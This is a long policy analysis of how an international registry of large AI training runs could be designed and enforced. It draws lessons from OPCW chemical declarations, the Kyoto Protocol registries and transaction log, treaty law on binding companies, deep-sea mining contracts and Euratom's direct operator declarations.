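The main practical weakness of state declarations is that many states file late and some do not file at all. The best figures on this come from the chemical treaty. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 90 states with something to declare for 2024 had reported by the end of March 2026, 21 of them after the deadline of 31 March 2025. Belgium filed one day late and Kuwait 364 days late. For activities in 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline, compared with 69 the year before.

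Even these figures overstate punctuality. The OPCW counts a state's whole filing as on time if the state declares one class of chemicals by the deadline and the rest later, according to a footnote in the January 2025 edition of its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

Missing reports are harder to count. A state with nothing to declare doesn't have to say so, although 11 chose to for 2024. So silence can mean either that a country has no relevant plants or that its officials have not done the work. The June edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) says that the secretariat wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024, to ask whether they still had anything to report. Tonga had still not made the first declaration that every new member must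 make. An AI registry could avoid some of this confusion by requiring every member to file each year, even if only to report that there were no large runs.

More states used to report late, with 48 doing so for 2003 and 47 for 2007. The number had fallen to 8 by 2018, then jumped to 28 for 2019, when the deadline came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It has since been between 15 and 22.

Supporters of state declarations can cite this as evidence that deadlines and technical help work. The OPCW sends reminders, trains officials, consults individually with governments that have trouble identifying what to declare, and runs a secure online system that 43 states used for their 2024 reports. In the nuclear field, the IAEA has committed to ensuring that states have competent authorities and to helping them set up accounting systems.

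It is unclear how much of the improvement came from this help. In November 2007 the OPCW's executive council formally asked members to file on time, but between 34 and 47 states were late for each of the next six reporting years. The number dropped sharply only with the reports for 2013. The training may have taken years to have an effect, or officials may have got used to the forms.

The pattern of lateness is more encouraging for AI than the totals. China, France, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States met the deadline in both 2025 and 2026. Forecasts also arrive more promptly than reports on the past year, and they are closer to what a registry of training runs would need. For 2026, 21 of 24 states sent their Schedule 1 forecasts on time, and 35 of 37 sent those for Schedules 2 and 3 on time. Countries with large chemical industries tend to have working national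 authorities, and something similar may be true of the few countries able to host the largest training runs.

None of this shows that the declarations are accurate. A state can file on time and still leave out the most important information. Iraq, for example, had a secret nuclear weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

Late declarations would also do more harm in AI than in chemicals, because a training run may have finished a month after the deadline, while a chemical plant would still be standing. MIRI's rule that a state must report before a run can start would help, because a slow government would hold up its own developers, who would have every reason to complain. A registry that required only notice could get much the same effect if national law forbade developers to begin until their government had confirmed that the agency had the declaration.

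## The case for combining the routes, with the Kyoto registries as a model

That confirmation could take seconds if the developer, its government and the agency used linked databases. The developer would enter its training run in a national register, which its government would keep to an international standard. The register would send the entry to a central log at the agency, where software would check it before it became final. Unlike dual filing, this design would need only one report. The company would supply the facts, as in direct filing, and the state would be responsible for its register, as with state declarations.

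Countries ran a system like this for greenhouse gases from 2007 to 2026. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions, and those that stayed below their limits could sell the difference.

### Units, accounts and the log

The treaty turned each country's limit for 2008 to 2012 into units, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The accounting rules, which the UN's climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, has published, give the sum:

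allowed units = emissions in the base year × the country's percentage × 5

The base year was usually 1990, and the five is the number of years covered. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a limit of 92% of that level would get 460 million units.

Every unit had a serial number made up of the period, the country that issued it, a code for its type and a unique number. Besides ordinary units, there were other types, including credits for projects in developing countries. If a country sold the emissions savings from a project within its borders, its registry changed the type code of an ordinary unit and added a project number. The rest of the serial number stayed the same, so a buyer could trace the unit back to its origin.

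Each government kept a national registry, an electronic database built to a common technical standard. It had accounts for the government, for each company the government had authorised to hold units, and for used or cancelled units. A unit could be in only one account at a time across all the registries. Companies could trade units, but the state remained responsible for meeting its target. The state also had to keep a reserve of at most 90% of its allowed units, which stopped it from selling everything and then missing the target.

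The UNFCCC secretariat ran the international transaction log, which connected the registries and checked what they did.

### One transfer from start to finish

Suppose a company in New Zealand sold 10,000 units to a company in Japan. The New Zealand registry would create a transaction number and send the log and the Japanese registry a proposal listing the units' serial numbers and the two accounts.

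The log then automatically checked for units that were already used or cancelled, appeared in more than one registry, or had an unresolved problem from an earlier transaction. It also checked that the companies were authorised, that both countries had the right to trade, and that the sale would not take New Zealand below its reserve.

According to the UNFCCC's *International Transaction Log*, if the proposal failed, the log sent back an error code that identified the failed check, and the New Zealand registry had to terminate the transfer. The secretariat also received a record of the problem for the next expert review of the country. A registry could ignore the log and complete the transfer, but the units would not count towards anybody's target until the country had fixed the problem.

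If the proposal passed, New Zealand's registry removed the units, Japan's added them, and both confirmed this to the log. The system cancelled any transaction that had not finished within 24 hours. In the log's last full year, the average transaction took 1.1 seconds, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025).

A separate process, called reconciliation, compared the units in each registry with the log's records. If an official changed a registry's database without proposing a transaction, the two would no longer match.

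The EU had its own emissions trading scheme with stricter rules, and its allowances were Kyoto units marked as valid for that scheme. The UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* explains that the international log forwarded proposed transfers involving EU registries to an EU log for a second set of checks. A group of countries could therefore add its own rules without building a separate system, which might suit an AI registry whose members disagree about how much to require.

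### Connections, volume and cost

The treaty's members adopted the detailed rules in November 2005 and wanted registries to be able to connect by April 2007. Japan connected first, in November 2007, followed by New Zealand and Switzerland in December and Russia in March 2008. Most EU countries connected together on 16 October 2008, a year after many of them had passed an independent assessment. Iceland connected in 2010 and Monaco in 2015. By September 2025, 38 national registries had a live connection. An AI registry would need fewer accounts, but three years from agreed rules to a working network is a long time in AI.

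The system handled billions of units. By November 2025 the UN had issued more than 2.4 billion credits for projects in developing countries, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). Twenty-four countries also carried 3.9 billion ordinary units over from the treaty's first period to its second.

In the last full year, registries proposed 5,105 transactions. The log rejected none, and reconciliation found no mismatches. But nearly all the transactions were cancellations, and none moved units from one country's registry to another's, because the treaty had stopped allowing that in 2023. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the log worked when the market was busy.

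The log was cheap to run. Members' fees for it came to about €3 million in 2010 and less than a quarter of that in 2022, though each country also had to pay for its own registry.

The log shut down on 31 March 2026, after trading had dwindled. The UNFCCC warned that most registries would then be unable to transfer or cancel units, because their software would still wait for the log's approval. A registry for training runs would have the same weakness. If its log went offline for a week, developers everywhere could not start new runs unless the rules let them start on a provisional entry.

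### Countries that lost the right to trade

A committee could suspend a country from trading if the country did not meet the treaty's accounting requirements. The country then had three months to submit a plan to correct the problem, according to the UNFCCC (2012). The table lists six suspensions. The information on Greece comes from InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, and the information on the others comes from the 2011 and 2012 editions of the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties*.

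| Country | Suspended | Reinstated | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 | National system for estimating emissions |
| Croatia | November 2009 | February 2012 | Calculation of its allowed units and reserve |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 | National system for estimating emissions |
| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 | National system for estimating emissions |
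| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 | National system for estimating emissions |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 | National system for estimating emissions |

Croatia resisted the longest. It appealed, refused to submit a plan while the appeal was pending, then withdrew the appeal and accepted the reviewers' figures. In 2012 the committee also found fault with Slovakia, but let it keep trading because its system was only partly impaired.

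Suspended countries lost business. Ukraine had sold more than 100 million units since 2009, the most of any developed country, according to The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (2012). Carbon Pulse's *UN bans Ukraine from using its carbon markets* (2016) reported that the UN had barred it from trading again for failing to comply with the treaty in the first period. A suspended country's companies could not trade abroad either, even if their own records were perfect. That is hard on the companies, but it gives them a reason to press their government to fix its system.

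The log enforced these suspensions by rejecting transfers, but teams of experts discovered the problems behind them by reading each country's emissions estimates and sometimes visiting. The reviews were slow. Of 38 review reports on the figures that countries submitted in 2010, 18 were finished more than a year after the countries' deadline.

### The thefts of January 2011

In January 2011 thieves took EU allowances from several national registries. The European Commission put the total at up to two million, including 475,000 from the Czech registry, according to EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits*. The law firm HFW counts 3.1 million, worth about €45 million, from accounts in Austria, Romania, Greece and the Czech Republic. It says the Czech theft happened while the registry operator's building was empty because of a bomb scare. The totals may differ partly because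 HFW includes a million allowances from a Romanian account, which other reports say were stolen in November 2010.

The thieves sold the Czech allowances within minutes, and nobody noticed until the next morning, according to Ecosystem Marketplace's *EU Says Emissions Allowance Theft Near $40 Million* (2011). The central checks evidently did not stop the theft. They tested whether the units, accounts and countries were valid, and a thief who controls a genuine account can propose a valid transfer.

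On 19 January the Commission suspended transfers in every EU registry, including those nobody had attacked. Companies could still receive allowances from governments and hand them in. According to IISD (2011), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, the member states backed the decision unanimously and agreed on minimum security requirements for reopening each registry. So one poorly protected registry could stop transfers in all the others, and the central body needed both the power to halt the network and a common security standard for reopening registries.

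Nobody could resell an entry about a training run, but someone with a stolen password could read it or file a false one, which the log would accept if the numbers were consistent. Requiring a second person at the company to confirm each entry through a different channel would make false entries harder to file.

### One registry for the EU, and the Paris Agreement's design

The law firm publisher JD Supra suggested that the thefts might shift political support towards abolishing national registries. The thefts strengthened the case for centralising, but a 2009 law had already required allowances issued from 2012 onwards to be held in a single EU registry. One registry is easier to secure and update than dozens, and every company faces the same rules for opening an account.

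In 2012 the EU moved its members' accounts into the Union registry, which the Commission operates. This involved recertifying and reconnecting 29 national registries, according to IISD. The national registries still existed in law. The Kyoto rules let countries share one system if each national registry stays distinct within it, so each state kept responsibility for its own accounts. An AI registry could start with a shared system like this. Few countries host very large training runs, and the others could use the shared system instead of building their own software for one or two entries a year.

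Article 6 of the 2015 Paris Agreement also allows countries to trade emission reductions, but under looser rules. No central log has to approve trades between countries in advance. Governments report their trades each year, and the secretariat compares the reports to find inconsistencies. Each participating country needs a registry, and the UN provides one for countries that have none. The UN also keeps a separate central registry for credits from projects it supervises.

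This system is late. The UN launched test versions of the registries in May 2026 and planned to release the final versions at the end of the year, according to Carbon Pulse's *UNFCCC pilots Article 6 registries* (2026). Fastmarkets' *Article 6.4* quotes an association of project developers complaining that countries had to make decisions before the registry for supervised projects was fully working.

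Checking afterwards is acceptable for carbon because governments can correct their accounts later. It works badly for training runs, for the same reason that late declarations do. The older Kyoto design, in which the check comes first, looks like the better model.

### A linked register for training runs

Suppose the developer is French and plans to start training in March 2027. It would log in to the French register and fill in the declaration, and the register would give the run an identifier such as FR-2027-P-0017 (the country, the year, P for pre-training, and a number). If the developer later fine-tuned the model on a large scale, that run would get its own identifier, with FR-2027-P-0017 listed as its parent.

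The register would send the entry to the central log. Many of the Kyoto checks have a rough equivalent:

| Kyoto check | Equivalent for a training run |
| --- | --- |
| Does the unit appear in more than one registry? | Has another run already booked the same chips for the same dates? |
| Did the country issue the unit properly? | Do the parameters, tokens, chips and dates fit the declared FLOP? |
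| Does the company have authorisation? | Is the developer registered, and has the compute provider confirmed the booking? |
| Does the country have the right to trade? | Has the agency suspended the state's register? |
| Is there an unresolved problem with the unit? | Has the developer failed to report the results of an earlier run? |
| Would the sale breach the country's reserve? | Do the developer's linked runs add up to more than the reporting threshold? |

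The check for double bookings shows why the log has to be central. Suppose the French run will use all 20,000 chips in a Norwegian data centre during March and April, and the Canadian register contains a run on 12,000 chips in the same building in April. Each entry would look fine to the country that holds it. The log would add them up, get 32,000 chips, and reject the second entry. It could also add up the parts of a run that a developer had split among several countries, if compute providers entered those smaller parts.

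If the entry passed, the log would accept it and record the time. The French authority and the agency would receive the information at the same time, so a slow ministry could not delay it. After training, the developer would add the actual figures and close the entry.

Reconciliation would reveal some kinds of government interference. If French officials later lowered the run's recorded compute from 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to bring it under a threshold, their register would no longer match the log. But they could still refuse a developer an account or order it to enter a false figure from the start, so reconciliation can't replace comparing independent filings.

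Software can multiply parameters by tokens, but it can't judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough or whether its forecast of the model's abilities is honest. The log would have to pass those parts of a declaration to the agency's staff. Automatic acceptance should mean only that the entry is complete and consistent, because a company might otherwise present it as official approval of the model.

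States would also have to agree on which fields to share internationally. Kyoto registries published account holders' names and holdings, and that much disclosure would be unacceptable for most training plans. The log could check for double-booking using only the location, dates and number of chips, but the FLOP check needs more of the developer's secrets.

### Runs that nobody enters

The comparison with Kyoto fails on the most important point, enforcement. A Kyoto unit existed only as an entry in a database, so if the registry terminated a transfer, the buyer got nothing. Chips will train a model whether or not the run has an identifier, so a rejection would not stop the run unless someone also withheld the chips. A compute provider could do that by requiring an accepted identifier from its customers, much as in the model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, but a developer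 with its own data centre could ignore the log and continue the run.

Owners of Kyoto units also wanted their units in the registry, because they could sell them there. A developer gains nothing from registering a run unless it needs the identifier to rent chips, import them or sell the finished model. Governments would have to create that need through their own laws.

The Kyoto transaction log checked transfers of emissions units but did not measure emissions. If a country had left a thousand factories out of its emissions estimates, all its transfers could still have passed, and only the expert reviewers might have noticed. A hidden training run is more like those missing emissions than like the units, so an AI registry would need its own reviewers to look for what the entries leave out.

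The log could give them a few leads. A developer might declare a fine-tuning run on a large model whose parent run does not appear anywhere, which would suggest that somebody had left it out. The log could also track chips, which resemble Kyoto units more closely than runs do. If states registered them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, the agency could do a sum like the one for nuclear material:

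unexplained computation = what the registered chips could do − what developers declared

A country with 100,000 H100s running at half their top speed could do about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in eight weeks. If its developers declared only the hypothetical run, the remaining capacity would be enough for four more of the same size. Most of that capacity would probably go to ordinary work, such as answering users' questions, so companies would have to report this work too before the remainder could suggest an undeclared run. The calculation would also miss smuggled chips.

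## Whether a treaty can bind a company directly

A treaty on training runs could include the sentence "Every developer shall notify the agency before a run above the reporting threshold." In most countries, that sentence alone would not legally require a developer to do anything, because a treaty is an agreement between states and creates duties for the states that join it. OpenAI can't join a treaty, and if it ignored the sentence, the other members could complain to the United States but would usually have no legal claim against the company.

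Treaties usually bind only states, but there are exceptions. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for genocide and war crimes, although it has no power over companies. States can also set up an institution whose rules bind companies, or let their courts apply a treaty as if it were national law. Alternatively, the treaty can bind only states, and a statute, a contract or a commercial need can make the company report its training runs.

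| Route | Who enforces the duty | Against whom | In a state that has not joined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supranational body | The body itself, with help from national courts | Companies that operate or sell in member states | No duty, unless the company also does business in a member state |
| Treaty clause that courts apply directly | National courts | Companies within those courts' reach | No duty |
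| National law that names the agency | A national regulator | Companies under that state's jurisdiction | No duty, unless the state passes such a law anyway |
| Contract with the agency | The agency, before whatever tribunal the contract names | Only companies that signed | The contract still binds a company that signed, but local courts may not enforce it |
| Condition of selling models or buying chips | Market regulators and export-control offices in member states | Anyone who wants the sales or the chips | Companies there must still file if they want either |

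### A supranational body

The European Commission can fine a developer because the EU's members agreed by treaty that EU regulations would apply inside their borders without further national laws. Euratom has similar power over nuclear operators. If a company refuses to pay a fine, though, the Commission has to rely on the courts and bailiffs of a country where the company has assets.

A worldwide body of this kind would need the United States and China to accept rules that other countries helped write, and American law makes that especially hard. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, made further decisions after the United States joined. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American courts could not enforce such decisions as law unless Congress acted.

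This problem would arise the first time an AI registry changed its threshold. In one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, states would meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, and other researchers want it revised every couple of months. If each change needed an act of Congress, American developers could be working to an outdated threshold for years. Congress could let a government department adopt the changes by regulation, but then the department would set the American threshold and the international body would only advise it.

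Scholefield and colleagues also describe proposals under which only an international laboratory could train models above 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP. The laboratory would presumably report its own runs, so the agency would not need to bind companies to report runs above that level. But it would still need states to stop companies from training such models.

### Treaty clauses that courts apply directly

The classic case on this point concerned railway workers' pay. Danzig, now Gdańsk in Poland, was a self-governing city under the protection of the League of Nations, and Poland ran most of its railways. In 1921 the two governments signed an agreement about Danzig railway officials who had moved into Polish service. Danzig wanted these officials to be able to sue the Polish railway administration for money promised to them in the agreement. Poland replied that it owed its duties under the agreement only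 to Danzig, and that Polish law alone governed the officials' employment.

In *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928), the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted Poland's general rule that a treaty cannot "as such" create direct rights and obligations for private individuals. But it added that governments can intend a treaty to contain definite rules for national courts to apply, and it concluded from the wording of the agreement that Poland and Danzig had intended this.

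The Danzig case is of limited help to an AI registry because the officials were claiming rights against a public railway, while a registry needs a duty that a public body can enforce against a private company. In the key passage, the English text quoted in the case summary *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig Case (the Beamtenabkommen)* mentions only "individual rights", while the French text also mentions obligations. Under either text, a court would look for clear wording. The duty in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, "Each Party shall report", plainly falls on governments. A court could at least apply a clause that named developers and gave them a deadline.

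American courts apply a stricter test. The International Court of Justice had found that the United States broke a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to have their consulate informed of their arrest, and ruled that they were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the ruling, but the Texas court refused.

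In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. It held that a treaty becomes binding domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be "self-executing" and the Senate approves it on that basis. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice. The Supreme Court read this as a promise of future political action, which judges could not enforce on their own.

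Under the decision, a president who supported a registry could not join an ordinary treaty and then order developers to file under it, because only Congress can turn such a treaty into domestic law. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that foreign judgments ordering a private party to do something are not generally entitled to enforcement. An American court might therefore not enforce an international tribunal's order that an American developer hand over a missing declaration.

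A treaty on training runs could in principle be self-executing. But the Senate has often attached declarations that a treaty is not self-executing, and Congress can override even a self-executing treaty with a later statute. Most American lawyers also think a treaty can't create a crime by itself. So Congress would probably have to legislate anyway if it wanted serious penalties for developers who failed to file.

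Some countries are more open to applying treaties directly. The Dutch constitution, for example, makes treaty provisions binding on everyone once they are published, if their content is suitable. A treaty could therefore require a company to report a training run in the Netherlands, but the Dutch rule wouldn't cover a run in Texas.

### National law that names the agency

A simpler treaty clause would read "Each Party shall require developers under its jurisdiction to file with the agency." Each government would then pass a law requiring this. Congress passed a similar law for the chemical industry in 1998, except that American companies report to their own government. Having companies report to an international agency instead would be a small legal change, though it could be harder politically.

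The treaty on compensation for oil spills from tankers offers a partial precedent. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea must pay contributions to an international fund, which invoices them directly. Member states must ensure under their own laws that the companies pay. However, the states report how much oil each company received, so the companies have a direct duty to pay but not to report.

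With this route, the developer would file with the agency, but the national regulator would impose any fine. The agency could only tell the regulator that a filing was missing or looked wrong. If the state then did nothing, the agency could complain about the state but would have no claim against the developer. A government could also repeal the law, which would break the treaty but mean its developers no longer had to file.

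Much therefore depends on how hard a state must try to make its companies comply. The law of deep-sea mining sets this out in unusual detail, and it also shows how a company can take on a duty to an international body by contract.

### Deep-sea mining: a contract with a state behind it

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica controls mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company that wants to explore there signs a contract with the Authority. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The standard contract requires the company to report directly to the Authority within 90 days of the end of each year.

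A company cannot sign without a sponsor, which must be the state whose nationality it has. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. States don't have to sponsor anyone, and a state that wants to explore on its own account doesn't need a sponsor.

In 2008 the small Pacific state of Nauru sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), but it later grew worried about its liability. Nauru argued that a sponsor liable for damage to the international seabed could lose more than it owned, whereas a country that allows a mine on land risks only what it already has. The International Seabed Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), what a sponsor has to do.

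The judges answered unanimously in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). They began from the same rule as the Danzig court, that the Convention binds only states. State sponsorship exists to make the Convention's rules effective for companies. The sponsoring state must "exercise best possible efforts" to make its company obey, but it does not have to guarantee that the company will. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence.

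The effort required depends on the risk, so a sponsor must supervise mining more strictly than exploration. The standard can also rise as scientific knowledge improves. The sponsor must pass laws and regulations and take administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. A private agreement between the sponsor and the company is not enough, partly because other states might never see it and could not rely on it.

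The same duties apply to rich and poor sponsoring states. The judges wanted to stop companies in rich countries from setting up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter rules, and they warned against sponsoring states "of convenience".

This would adapt fairly well to training runs. A state would need an enforceable law requiring its developers to report, and an office to check that they do. The state would have to watch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP more closely than one of 10²³. It would break the treaty if it had no regulator, but not if a developer deceived a competent one.

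The liability rules would be harder to transfer to an AI treaty. According to ITLOS, a sponsoring state owes compensation under the Convention only if its own failure led to damage. A missing declaration rarely causes damage by itself, and it would be hard to prove that one led to harm from a model. An AI treaty would therefore need separate sanctions for states that let their developers avoid reporting.

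The Seabed Disputes Chamber can also decide disputes between the Authority and a contractor. Every member state must enforce the Chamber's decisions as it would those of its own highest court. That is a strong power for an international tribunal, but it doesn't extend to the United States, which has never joined the Convention.

### The Metals Company turns to Washington

NORI now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that also owns Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd., which Tonga sponsors. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed under American law, including in international waters. Soon afterwards, The Metals Company announced that it would seek permission through its American subsidiary. A 1980 law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration issue such permits. At the time, the Authority had not finished its rules for commercial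 mining.

The Authority had no contract with the American subsidiary, so its council asked its legal and technical commission to investigate whether the companies that had signed contracts were breaking their obligations. NORI's contract was due for renewal in July 2026, and in June the company asked ITLOS to stop the Authority from cancelling it, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. TOML brought a parallel case. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

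The Chamber issued provisional orders on 18 July. They apply only until a final judgment and, as EJIL: Talk! points out, do not settle who is right. *ITLOS issues landmark ruling backing Nauru, Tonga Seabed Mining contractors* (2026), from the Pacific news service PINA, is therefore premature in treating them as a victory for the companies. The Authority extended NORI's contract later that month and again delayed its mining rules, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

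NOAA certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's American subsidiary, and on 30 September two conservation groups sued the agency for failing to show the public the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

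Other companies have taken the same route. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said in June that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*).

The Authority may still win in court, and a permit does not mean mining has begun. But The Metals Company has so far kept a contract with the Authority while one of its subsidiaries applied to a government that does not recognise the Authority's control. Because a contract binds only the company that signed it, an AI agency would need the parent company to sign one that covers every subsidiary. Otherwise, a developer could train its largest models through a subsidiary that the contract does not bind.

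The contract also gave NORI and TOML standing to sue. If an AI agency tried to expel a developer for filing late, the agency could also end up in court, where it would have to show that it had given the developer a fair hearing.

An AI agency would also have less to offer companies. The International Seabed Authority can give a contractor exclusive rights to explore part of the seabed, which is a good reason to accept a good deal of paperwork, but a developer gets nothing comparable for registering a training run.

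### Markets and chips

Members of the Convention must not recognise rights to seabed minerals that a company acquires outside the system. If The Metals Company mines with only an American permit, other countries might refuse to buy the metal. They could do this without binding the company or persuading the United States to join.

Members of an AI registry could use their markets in the same way, as the EU already does. Their regulators could block an unregistered model or fine its seller, whether or not the developer's home country had joined. These measures would not affect a developer that used its model only in its home country or inside the company.

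Governments could use chip exports to influence some of those developers. Belfield's plan would withhold chips from whole countries whose rules fall short, but a government could also make reporting large training runs a condition of each buyer's export licence. A developer that broke the condition would lose its next shipment, though it could still train on the chips it had.

Strictly speaking, neither condition obliges a developer to report, since the developer can refuse and accept the loss. But losing access to the European market or to the next generation of chips may deter the largest companies more than a fine would.

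### American and Chinese developers

The most dependable way to bind American developers is an act of Congress ordering them to file directly with the agency. Congress could pass one with or without a treaty. With a treaty, the United States would also owe a duty to the other members, so repealing the law would strain relations with them. Relying on the treaty alone would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then invite years of litigation over whether the treaty was self-executing.

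In China, too, the practical route is national law. The constitution does not specify what force treaties have in Chinese courts. Courts apply some treaties directly in commercial cases, but a 2023 law on foreign relations bars applying treaties in ways that harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. A Chinese judge probably would not order a developer to report to an international body based on a treaty clause alone. The government could impose the duty quickly, since developers already have to file information about many public AI services with the national internet regulator.

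Contracts could bind individual companies in the United States and China. Courts in both countries generally enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, so a contract could set a fixed payment for each missing declaration and send disputes to an arbitrator. But both countries limit the treaty's use to commercial disputes, and a court might decide that reporting a training run to a public agency isn't commercial. A Chinese company would also be unlikely to sign without its government's approval.

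The EU's conditions for selling in its market already apply to American developers, and would apply to Chinese developers that sell there. Such conditions are the best legal tool available if Washington or Beijing refuses to join a treaty, but they would not cover a run whose owner never intended to sell the model abroad. To cover those runs, both governments would have to order their own developers to report them.

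## What Euratom shows about direct declarations by operators

In 1957, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty founding the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. The treaty required anyone who ran a nuclear plant to report directly to Euratom's Commission. The European Commission took over this work in 1967, and operators have continued to report directly.

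### Why governments agreed to it

Euratom's founders wanted nuclear power quickly. Article 1 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives Euratom the task of creating the conditions for the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries". Much of the enriched uranium would have to come from the United States, which wanted assurance that nobody would make weapons with it. West Germany's neighbours wanted similar assurance about German plants, and a common inspectorate could provide it without singling Germany out. The IAEA, which dates from the same year as the treaty, was not yet inspecting anything.

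Governments could also draw on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put the world's most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. In a thesis on nuclear controls, Ozga (2001) found that states negotiating regional systems saw merit in parts of the plan but often refused the sacrifices it required. Euratom's founders accepted some of them, including common ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium.

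The Commission's job is fairly narrow, however. Under Article 77, it checks that operators do not divert nuclear material from the uses they have declared. It does not decide whether a declared use is wise, and its checks do not cover material in military use. An AI agency with the same job would check that a developer had trained the model it declared, without deciding whether anyone should train such a model. Governments would probably accept such an agency more easily than one that approves or rejects training runs.

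### What an operator files

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), a company that decides to build a nuclear fuel plant in Spain must send the Commission and the Spanish government a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options. By the time it applies for a construction licence, it must also have told the Commission who will own and run the plant, where it will be and how much it will produce. The complete technical description is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Operators give this description in a questionnaire, which for a reactor has 59 items, from a map of the site to the number of rods in a fuel element.

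The Commission then writes rules for that plant, after consulting the company and the government. These "particular safeguard provisions" divide the plant into material balance areas and specify where the company must measure its material and how often it must take stock. An AI agency could similarly decide once which logs the owner of a large computing cluster must keep, instead of negotiating this before every run.

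Once the plant holds nuclear material, the company must report all changes in its stock each month, within 15 days of the end of the month. This is half the time states have under the IAEA's standard template. If nothing changed, the company must still send a report carrying over the old balance. The Commission therefore doesn't have to guess what a missing report means, whereas the OPCW has to guess when a country sends no declaration.

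Every calendar year, the company also measures all the nuclear material it holds. It gives the Commission at least 40 days' notice, and it reports any difference from its records within 30 days of the measurement.

Before sending nuclear material out of the EU, the company must notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing. This rule applies to consignments above one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the sum is:

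effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

Enrichment is the share of the uranium that is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. 100 kilograms of uranium count as 0.16 effective kilograms at 4% enrichment and 81 at 90%.

Article 79 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires operators to tell their own government's authorities about what they send to the Commission. This answers one objection to direct filing, that a home government might know less about its own companies than an agency abroad. Under such a rule, the Spanish government would know that a Spanish company had filed, but it could not delay the filing.

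The regulation also makes different parties responsible for punctuality and accuracy. In countries without nuclear weapons, the government names a representative for each nuclear site, who collects a general description of the site and sends it to the Commission on time. The operators remain responsible for ensuring that the information about their plants is correct and complete. An AI registry could use the same rule to hold a company responsible for a false statement that an office passes on in good faith.

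### What changed in 2025

The current regulation took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced one from 2005. According to the European Commission (2025), the duties it imposes depend more than before on how useful the material could be for weapons. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves revision of Euratom safeguarding regulation* lists electronic declarations, earlier attention to safeguards in plant design, and rules for places that hold small quantities.

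Those rules also let national authorities file for small operators. An authority can ask to group the holders of small amounts of nuclear material in its country, as long as they hold no more than one effective kilogram in total. The authority then supervises the group and files for it. An AI registry with a low reporting threshold could do the same, with the largest developers filing directly and national authorities filing for universities and start-ups.

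The reform was slow, though. According to the European Commission, a 2022 evaluation found that the old regulation had worked but had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023 and adopted it in May 2025. The new forms for monthly reports will not apply until October 2028, six years after the evaluation. The nuclear industry can probably tolerate that delay, but an AI registry that took six years to change its forms or thresholds would collect reports on the wrong training runs for much of that time.

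### Inspectors and penalties

The Commission has its own inspectors, who have access to the relevant places, records and people at any time. If a company refuses an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can order the inspection and seek the court's approval afterwards.

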